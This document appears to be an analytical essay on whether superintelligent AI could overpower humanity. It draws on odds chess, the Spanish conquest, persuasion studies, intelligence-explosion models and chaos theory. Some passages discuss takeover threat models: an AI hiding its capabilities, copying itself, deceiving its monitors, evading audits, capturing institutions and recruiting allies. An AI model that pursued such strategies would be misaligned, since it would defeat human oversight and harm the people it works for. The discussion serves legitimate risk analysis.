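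The 90-minute rook-odds games were played at an event in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela played at blitz speed, often in a dozen games at once. In every game a human won, the human's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares these games with three-minute ones against top-50 players and estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points. Between two players on equal terms, a 600-point gap gives the stronger one about 97% of the points. The post also estimates that in slow games, a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even when Leela gives up a rook, and about 2600 when it gives up a knight.

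Against strong grandmasters who have time to think, Leela's advantage therefore runs out at a handicap of around a knight, well short of a queen. In faster games it can overcome a much larger handicap. In a public challenge in March 2026, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and the humans had three minutes plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, won more games than he lost, by 20 to 14. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so even one extra second a move helped them.

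People predicted these limits badly. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* used the rating value of a pawn to estimate that AlphaZero without its queen would play at a rating of about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. Benjamin's 94% supports the claim about grandmasters. But in March 2025, Kaufman estimated that a player needed a rating between 2300 and 2400 to break even with Leela at queen odds in five-minute games. The paper's estimate was at least 800 points too low, mainly because it counted pieces and ignored how much a specialised engine can gain from human mistakes.

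We should expect similar estimates for a contest with humanity to be no better. Chess has no secret moves, alliances, new technology or betrayal, all of which titotal agrees would favour the more intelligent side. Players also take turns, whereas a fast machine in the real world could act many times before people responded. On the other hand, a missing knight is only about 8% of an army, and a new AI system might own nothing. People might also be able to turn off the AI's computer, which a grandmaster losing to Leela cannot do. The experiments show that greater ability can make up for a substantial shortage of resources, but only up to a point, and they don't show how much more intelligence would make up for a smaller army.

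### The Spanish conquest of the Americas

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. They argue that if a small lead in technology and planning was enough for the conquistadors to win, a much larger lead should be enough for a machine.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. He nearly lost in 1520, when the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. The survivors found refuge in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Smallpox then reached the capital and killed many of its defenders, including the emperor who had expelled Cortés. When fewer than a thousand Spaniards returned to besiege the city in 1521, tens of thousands of allies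 from Tlaxcala and other local states fought alongside them.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the Spanish conquest mainly to disease and divisions among native peoples, with steel weapons as a further advantage. Restall also disputes that the conquest was quick or complete. An independent Inca state survived until 1572, and the last Maya kingdom until 1697. Other expeditions with the same weapons failed. About 300 men marched inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived.

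Some episodes fit Yudkowsky and Soares' account better. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. But a civil war had just divided the empire, and Pizarro later depended on local allies. The Portuguese took the ports of Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 without unfamiliar diseases weakening the defenders. Technology and planning mattered, but they worked best where the other side was already divided.

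A few hundred well-equipped Spaniards needed local allies to defeat the Aztec empire, which weakens the claim that a small lead is enough. But the alliances also show how a newcomer with few resources can use other people's. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to fight the Aztecs and ended up as subjects of Spain, although they kept some privileges. A machine might similarly win one country's help by offering it an advantage over another. Disease also helped the Spaniards, and it might help a machine too, since machines can't get sick and one with access to a laboratory might not have to wait for an epidemic to arrive by chance.

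The peoples of the Americas never united against the Spaniards, so the conquest isn't evidence of what happens when all of humanity recognises a common enemy. It was also a contest between societies. Cortés had ships, reinforcements from Cuba and an empire across the Atlantic, so his success is weak evidence of what individual cognitive ability can achieve without them.

### Persuasion

An AI that can persuade people to use their resources on its behalf doesn't need to own those resources. The blogger Timothy Lee doubted that AI would be very good at persuasion. In the discussion of an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argued that people are most easily persuaded by those they trust, and that talking in person works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person, so he expected it to be at a huge disadvantage.

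Later experiments are evidence against his view. In written conversations, chatbots were at least as good as people at changing participants' minds, even without friendship or personal contact.

Success in open argument doesn't show that secret persuasion would work as well, and a machine that planned to take control could hardly argue for that openly. A chatbot that covertly argued against a policy whenever a user brought it up might get few chances, and users would be more likely to notice if it raised the subject itself. Still, even a tiny effect could decide a close referendum.

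A machine could also argue openly for something less alarming than its final aim, such as a new data centre or a contract to run a ministry's computers. It might need to convince only a few people. We can't infer from an experiment's average result whether one tired administrator would hand over a password, or whether a general would disobey an order. But changing someone's mind about a policy is very different from getting them to give up control of their government. In a real struggle, rival AIs might warn people not to trust the machine, and many people would refuse to listen to it, as one of Lee's readers remarked.

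### Governing before and resisting afterwards

Even if a strong enough optimiser could overcome every opponent, it would not follow that governance is futile. Before such a system exists, governing AI means influencing companies, investors and states, none of which is superintelligent. Laws might fail to restrain them, but for familiar reasons such as distrust between countries and the profits at stake. A government would have to resist the optimiser itself only after someone had built it.

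Yudkowsky and Soares think that resistance at that stage would be hopeless, and therefore demand an international halt to the development of more capable AI. Their pessimism about resistance is a reason to govern sooner. Suppose a policy lowers the probability of anyone building an uncontrollable system by p, and people would have a probability r of regaining control if someone did build it. The policy then lowers the probability of permanently losing control by

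p × (1 − r)

If p is 10 percentage points and people would recover nine times out of ten, the policy prevents only one point of risk. If they would never recover, it prevents all 10. Someone who believes resistance would fail should therefore value an effective halt more than someone who doesn't.

Governments may not recognise the last safe moment for a halt until it has passed. The persuasion experiments also suggest that AI could influence the political debate well before it could overpower anybody. For example, a company that opposed a halt could use a persuasive chatbot to campaign against it.

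Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that trying to keep AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and concentrates power. They favour resilience, with many forms of control over how people use AI. These include audits, monitoring, automatic circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The equivalent in odds chess would be removing pieces from the machine's side before the game and checking that it hadn't got them back.

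That seems sensible whatever one thinks about superintelligence, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude "superintelligent" AI from their account of how people and machines will divide the work, because they consider the usual concept incoherent. Anyone who thinks a machine could learn to evade audits and acquire its own access needs a further reason to trust these controls. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence will see a halt as a dangerous concentration of power to prevent a threat nobody has described clearly.

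### States, markets and rival AIs

The case for resistance is stronger if we compare the machine with institutions instead of individuals. States and markets are powerful optimisers. A city of ten million people gets food every day although nobody plans the whole supply. A random arrangement of trucks and shops would almost never achieve this. Groups can also reason well with the right methods. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that in Tetlock's forecasting contest, the best ways of combining many people's predictions were on the right side of 50% for 86% of daily forecasts.

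Other AIs would strengthen the opposition. Lee expects a competitive economy with many AIs, not a single winner. A reader of Understanding AI added that by the time a powerful AI arrived, businesses with slightly weaker AIs would already have taken today's easy profits and repaired many of the security flaws in today's computers. Titotal likewise suggests that a less intelligent but controllable AI, with humanity's resources behind it, might defeat a much more intelligent one. The odds games give this some support, since a weaker player with enough extra material does win.

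But a machine that could capture an institution might not have to defeat it. Officials act on the reports they read, and companies do what their customers pay for. Lee thinks that if a stranger started asking a firm's employees oddly specific questions, the firm would notice and tell its employees not to answer. One of his readers pointed out that large organisations regularly fall for fraudulent emails.

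A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* went further and argued that existing governments would be fairly easy to topple, and have survived because no inhuman opponent has tried. The commenter's example was Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes, which they thought could have wrecked the economy if the Germans had pursued it ruthlessly enough. Another commenter replied that the British government could have issued more secure notes and used tax and bank records to reverse suspicious gains in wealth. They argued that societies can change their own rules in an emergency, as countries did when they gave up the gold standard.

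This second commenter seems right that institutions are less brittle than their written rules suggest, but emergency changes require agreement, and a clever opponent would try to prevent that agreement. States already compete with one another, and each would be tempted to keep a powerful machine on its own side for as long as possible. Rival AIs might also gain more by bargaining with each other than by protecting people. The number of potential opponents is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the opposition. For example, the Aztecs' neighbours joined Cortés against them.

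Speed could be an even greater problem. A machine that thought thousands of times faster than people could do several lifetimes of planning between weekly cabinet meetings. But it could not build a power station or win an election that much faster. Governments can also prepare some responses in advance, such as automatic limits on trading or access to computers.

Much then depends on when people notice the threat. Titotal imagines that the world's armies discover a rogue AI while it still relies on people for electricity and computers, and argues that intelligence would be little help against a missile heading for its servers. Several readers replied that a capable machine would not reveal itself at its weakest, but would make allies, copy itself elsewhere and gather resources in secret, as a clever person in its position would. That is a good reply, but hiding is risky too. The machine has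 to keep deceiving everyone who monitors it, and its rivals have time to catch up. Moving early avoids those risks, but the machine then has to fight while its opponents still control most of what it needs.

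## Diminishing returns to intelligence

A machine short of resources could try to compensate by becoming more capable. How well this worked would depend on what the extra ability achieved and how hard it was to get. Either could show diminishing returns, with each further gain in ability achieving less than the one before or taking more effort to get.

A brilliant general who becomes even more brilliant may win hardly any more battles, because supplies and weather now decide most of them. This is an example of diminishing *returns to intelligence*, where extra cognitive ability has less and less effect on the world. A company faces diminishing *returns to research* if each doubling of its research effort improves its AI's ability by less than the last. Machines might soon far surpass people in intelligence but gain little power from it if only the returns to intelligence diminish. If only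 the returns to research diminish, a far superior machine would be very powerful, but it might take centuries to build.

### Doctors, mayors and chief executives

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the returns to intelligence fall as plans reach further into the future and planners rely more on rules of thumb and less on prediction. Other engineers can judge a bridge design on its merits before construction starts, but nobody can judge a chief executive's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman therefore expect a superhuman engineer to be worth much more than a superhuman chief executive.

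They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. If superior intelligence adds little to strategy, the second firm would lose little by keeping a human in charge. They think a struggle for control of the world would be similar, because people would have AI systems to write code, find security flaws and simulate the effects of decisions.

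The evidence comes from Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the Swedish army's entrance tests to compare men in different occupations. Scores average 5, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
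| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the average. Even the heads of large firms are less than one standard deviation above it. They find it implausible that firms could do better by hiring cleverer people, given how much firms already pay their chief executives.

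The table shows who gets each job, which is weak evidence about what makes people good at it. Medical schools select students by exam results, but voters don't choose mayors that way. Chief executives' scores also rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7. Running a larger firm presumably involves more people and longer plans, so on Barak and Edelman's account we might have expected scores to fall. A reader of their essay also questioned how they sorted the professions. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a long-term programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman completed it, whereas many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election.

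AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but corrects it. Leading well can still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find, but the marginal benefit of intelligence (the improvement from having a little more of it) falls. This would explain the Swedish scores if chief executives also need something else, such as charisma. A board that has to choose between a slightly cleverer candidate and a much more charming one loses little by choosing charm, but the developers of an AI might not have to choose between intelligence and charm.

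A small advantage can also be decisive if it recurs. The writer Gwern objects that sceptics overlook nonlinear returns to small advantages in intelligence. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests. It wins a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. A small advantage therefore helps a company that makes thousands of similar trades much more than a government that fights one war.

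### What else a project needs

An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks we should likewise ask what runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five factors in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
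- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and institutions prevent people from doing many things that are technically possible.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Most of these limits are more restrictive in the short run than in the long run. A scientist who is waiting for slow animal experiments might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Amodei therefore expects these factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects intelligence to get around many of them later. He also assumes an AI that wants to respect legal and social limits, so those limits are weaker for a machine that is trying to seize power.

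He expects high returns to intelligence in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way of reading or editing genes, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

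The delay over CRISPR is good evidence that people miss things a smarter mind might have seen. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold increase, because we know only about the missed opportunities that somebody eventually found. Amodei also says that a lack of support delayed many discoveries for years, and smarter researchers wouldn't necessarily persuade funders.

Measurements of software development show how a scarce input can limit the gains from an abundant one. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the collaboration platform GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools, and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of recorded sets of code changes by 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of finished releases by 30%. Across four large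 app stores, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

The gap between 180% and 30% somewhat overstates the loss. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, because these agents can't release software themselves. Without these agents, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than 30%.

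Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the people who still review, test and launch the software. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This number expresses how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and anything below 1 means that the shortage eventually limits the result. To see how severe 0.25 is, suppose that AI work X and human work H matter equally and both start at 1. Output is then

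Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI's work raises output by 21%. Making it infinite raises output by only 26%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model without such a hard limit. It treats research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive labour and P is physical labour and equipment. With P fixed, a thousandfold increase in C raises research effort about 126-fold, and further increases continue to raise it. The exponent 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending, which is about 70%. But that share reflects the mix of people and equipment in today's laboratories, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if they had a thousand times as many minds and no more equipment.

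The software study usefully measured real output, but in a setting where AI produced more code and people still handled the later stages. An AI that could also review and launch software reliably would remove some of the bottleneck, but users would have no more time to try new apps.

### A model of self-improvement

Low returns to intelligence might matter less if a machine could increase its intelligence quickly enough. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recasts Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself.

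He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split more atoms. The reaction would grow if each neutron led on average to more than one in the next round, and die out if it led to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same average would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would improve more slowly than one that can rewrite its own software immediately.

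A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns:

dI/dt = Iᵏ

Here I is the machine's ability, t is time in some unit, and dI/dt is the rate at which ability grows. The exponent k determines how much the machine's present ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, doubling ability doubles the rate. If k is ½, doubling ability raises the rate by only 41%. Starting from I = 1, the solutions are:

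- for k = ½, I = (1 + t/2)²
- for k = 1, I = eᵗ, which is exponential growth
- for k = 2, I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1

The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considered a still weaker feedback, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of ability. After a long time T, ability then grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than linearly. In the table below, this machine starts from 2, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and a machine starting from 1 would never improve.

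| Growth rate | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| I² | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| I | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| √I | 61 | 1,998 |
| log I | 177 | about 78,600 |

All four machines in this model eventually reach a million, so diminishing returns don't create a ceiling. They do affect the waiting time enormously, but so does the choice of time unit. The machine that grows at √I takes about five and a half years to reach a million if one unit is a day, and nearly 2,000 years if it is a year.

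Felten's evidence for weak feedback comes from computer chess, where programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. He thinks it plausible that designing better machines is similar, though he adds that we can't know.

However, the straight line is partly a result of how chess players measure skill. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ratings are therefore logarithmic, like bits of optimisation power. A plot of the programs' odds of beating one fixed opponent would show exponential growth in the same games. Neither scale measures how quickly a machine can produce the next improvement to itself, which we need to know to apply the growth equation.

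### Yudkowsky against Thorstad

Yudkowsky describes three broad possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns to effort are logarithmic and soon run out. If 1,000 units of work yield log(1,000), or 6.908, units of improvement, adding those units to the original work raises the yield only to 6.915, and the next round adds almost nothing. In "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up a growing world economy without any one system pulling far ahead. In an "intelligence explosion", a machine gets more out of each round of improvement than it put in, and can start the next round quickly.

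He has two main arguments for the explosion. First, evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain apparently didn't become drastically harder. Second, people have used inventions such as farming, science and computers to make further inventions, but they have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve the machinery that does its thinking, so he expects it to advance much faster than humanity has.

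Yudkowsky calls his account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified". The account is some evidence that brains had not reached steeply diminishing returns, but natural selection and engineering search so differently that we can infer little from it about the next step for AI. His point about reinvestment is stronger, because human progress has lacked such reinvestment. We still can't infer from it how large the gains would be.

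*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that such a large claim needs far better evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but the growth rate fell instead. Thorstad also expects good ideas to become harder to find, because people find the easiest ones first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

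Another of his reasons is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time became instant and the rest couldn't go any faster, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. He also denies that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

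Thorstad is particularly critical of Bostrom's model, in which

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" here to mean the amount of skilled design effort, not a score in bits. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. If the machine does the designing, its effort is proportional to I, so constant recalcitrance gives the growth equation with k = 1. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, each gain makes the next one easier, and the equation has k = 2, so ability becomes infinite in a finite time.

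Bostrom supported his claim of falling recalcitrance with the history of computing, supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled capacity every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists have found that chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that companies kept up the pace of doubling only by spending far more on research. This strong reply removes Bostrom's case for k = 2.

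The falling productivity of research doesn't by itself show that self-improvement would fizzle rather than explode. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the effort needed for each doubling rose only 18-fold. If automated researchers did this work, and twice the capacity meant twice as much research, the supply of research would grow much faster than the effort needed, and k would be about 1.8. Thorstad could fairly answer that research effort wouldn't rise in proportion to capacity, because extra copies of an AI might duplicate each other's work, and better chips need new factories as well as new ideas.

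### Estimates for AI research

Some recent studies avoid the problem of factories by examining whether AI could improve its own software fast enough on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. The key number is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is two, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. The same chips can then run four times as many automated researchers, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If the number is one half, the chips can run only 41% more researchers, and progress slows. A value of one corresponds to k = 1 in the growth equation.

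Eth and Davidson report, as one example of software progress, that the computing power needed to run image-recognition programs at a given standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. From this and other evidence they conclude that the number is probably above one, and that AI able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better systems within months. Their measure of effort relies on counting human researchers, which is a rough guide to work by machines.

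Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If thinking can't replace experiments, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as the prices of the two changed. One model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing power and an explosion is plausible. Another, which counts experiments close to the size of the companies' largest models, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

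Eth and Davidson point out that experiments need less computing power when algorithms improve. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also make the largest models effectively larger, so the number of full-sized experiments stays the same. The data can't settle the dispute, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which keeps the number of large experiments almost constant, could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong.

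In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He suggests that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power. In this model, an intelligence explosion happens only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually slow down the rest, while if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

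He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above one is enough. The 95% intervals run from 0.60 to 8.22 and from 0.45 to 2.52, so either could easily be below one. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth, so better measurements of efficiency would be especially valuable. The model covers only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion that it predicts.

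An "explosion" in this sense could also begin gently. If the lower of the two returns stayed at 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. The acceleration would still be self-sustaining, but for a long time people might find it hard to distinguish from steady progress.

AI already does a good deal of this research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Tadepalli's model allows a rough idea of what such a share could mean. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, the most it can multiply research by is

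(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he puts at 0.61. A share of 26% could at most roughly double research output. A share of 50% could multiply it by about 6, and 90% by more than 350. The speed of the rise since February is therefore more important than the 26% itself. But leading work under supervision isn't the same as doing it alone, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

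Forecasters disagree about how soon that will happen. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Later that month, in a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

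A measured speed-up would be good evidence that AI is contributing to its own improvement, but weaker evidence that the process could sustain itself, because companies are also adding chips and people. Amodei expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but thinks the effect on the world will be smaller than many imagine, because the speed of experiments and other outside factors will limit what it can do.

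### How quickly Go programs passed people

Go is a common counterexample to the idea that diminishing returns will keep AI only slightly above the human level. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with nothing but the rules and learned by playing against itself for three days. By one informal estimate, it spent only half an hour at about the level of human players. Later hours of training improved it less than earlier ones, but by then no person could compete with it.

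The growth equation shows why diminishing returns didn't prevent this. With k = ½, ability rises from 1 to 2 in 0.83 units of time and from 2 to 4 in 1.17. If the best human is at 2, the machine reaches twice that level soon after passing it, even though each doubling takes longer. Diminishing returns would hold a machine near the human level only if they became severe at just that point, and there is usually no reason to expect that.

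AlphaGo Zero's quick passage through the human range is a good answer to anyone who infers from diminishing returns alone that AI will stop near the human level. It is much weaker evidence that AI in general will pass through that range as quickly. The half-hour it took doesn't include the years DeepMind's researchers spent on earlier versions. Chess programs took decades to get from beginner to champion. AlphaGo Zero also didn't redesign itself, so its success isn't an example of the feedback in Good's argument.

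Go is also unusually easy to practise, because a program can play millions of games against itself and each one ends with a clear winner. Barak and Edelman explain why long projects in the real world are harder to learn from. Suppose every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, and the learner finds out only at the end whether the project succeeded. The learner gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

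The comparison therefore seems fair for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the results, but poor for politics and business strategy. Even in software, general-purpose AI has improved more slowly than AlphaGo Zero. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled person, for a model to complete it with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli reports that on software and research tasks this length has doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, models would take between two and a half years and a little over four to progress from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a working month. Rivals would have time to copy the leader's methods, though governments often take longer to agree on a treaty.

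## Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some forecasts fail no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. In a *chaotic system*, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially, so even a mind with nearly complete, nearly perfect measurements would soon be unable to predict events. Heninger and Johnson argue from this that a superintelligence would face low limits on its performance in some tasks we care about, including predicting what a human brain will do.

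### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculates how fast uncertainty grows on a simplified pinball table, a flat, frictionless surface with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball is a small distance d to one side of where the player thinks it is. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. The ball then travels at least L to the next disk, so it arrives at least 2L/R × d, or 5d, from where the player expected it. After N bounces, an initial uncertainty d₀ has grown to

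d_N ≥ (2L/R)ᴺ × d₀ = 5ᴺ × d₀

If d₀ is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces multiply it by 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Initial uncertainty | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
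| A millionth of a millimetre | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

Improving the precision a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the forecast only from about 3 bounces to 12. Each tenfold improvement adds 1.4 bounces. A machine with far better cameras than ours could therefore predict only slightly further ahead.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as an absolute limit, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But for something as heavy as a pinball, the principle alone allows much greater precision. With an 80-gram ball and a tenth of a second between bounces, the limit is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would extend the forecast to about 22 bounces. The roughness and heat of surfaces made of atoms are a better reason to stop at 12. This correction only slightly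 weakens Heninger's argument, because the ten extra bounces require ten million times more precision.

### From unpredictability to a ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson generalise from such cases. Every measurement has limited precision, every calculation rounds its numbers, and outside forces disturb every system. Heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that nobody can remove. In a chaotic system, all of these errors grow until the forecast is useless. An agent that can't predict the results of its actions can't plan around them, so additional intelligence becomes much less useful.

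The last step is the weakest, because a pinball player can do well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. Heninger explains that experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns the ball to them.

Chaos still allows short-range forecasts and many statistical ones. A couple planning a June wedding can't find out in January whether it will rain on the day, but they can look up how often it rains at the venue in June. An insurer can make a profit using such averages without predicting individual storms.

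Chaos can make even statistical predictions fail. Heninger and Johnson describe *non-stationary* chaos, in which the averages themselves change unpredictably, and *multistable* chaos, in which a system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts. If a new country might settle into either lasting peace or repeated coups, the average of the two describes neither outcome. Even these systems can have a few regularities, such as how the energy of a turbulent fluid divides between large and small eddies. A superintelligence might find some that we have missed.

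How much all this limits a powerful mind depends on which systems are chaotic, and the evidence varies widely.

| System | Evidence of chaos |
|---|---|
| Pinball between disks | Follows from the geometry |
| Weather | Well established, though the length of the limit is in dispute |
| Single neurons and sense organs | Found in experiments, under some conditions |
| Whole human brain | Clear during epileptic seizures, disputed otherwise |
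| Road traffic | Flow can vary chaotically |
| Financial markets | Conjectured, and hard to distinguish from noise |

### Weather and the two-week limit

Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages predict better. The better-known limit of two weeks goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this history and report that later simulations gave slightly higher limits of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

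With errors that always double in the same time, as on the pinball table, there is no fixed limit. Each halving of the initial error buys the same extra time. Many meteorologists believe the atmosphere is worse than this because small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes 7 days to spread from weather patterns 500 km across to patterns 1,000 km across, 3.5 days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and half as long again for each smaller size. The total is

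7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

however small the pattern in which the error began. Specialists call this the "real" butterfly effect. If it holds, even a nearly perfect measurement of the atmosphere would not give a useful forecast for the fifteenth day.

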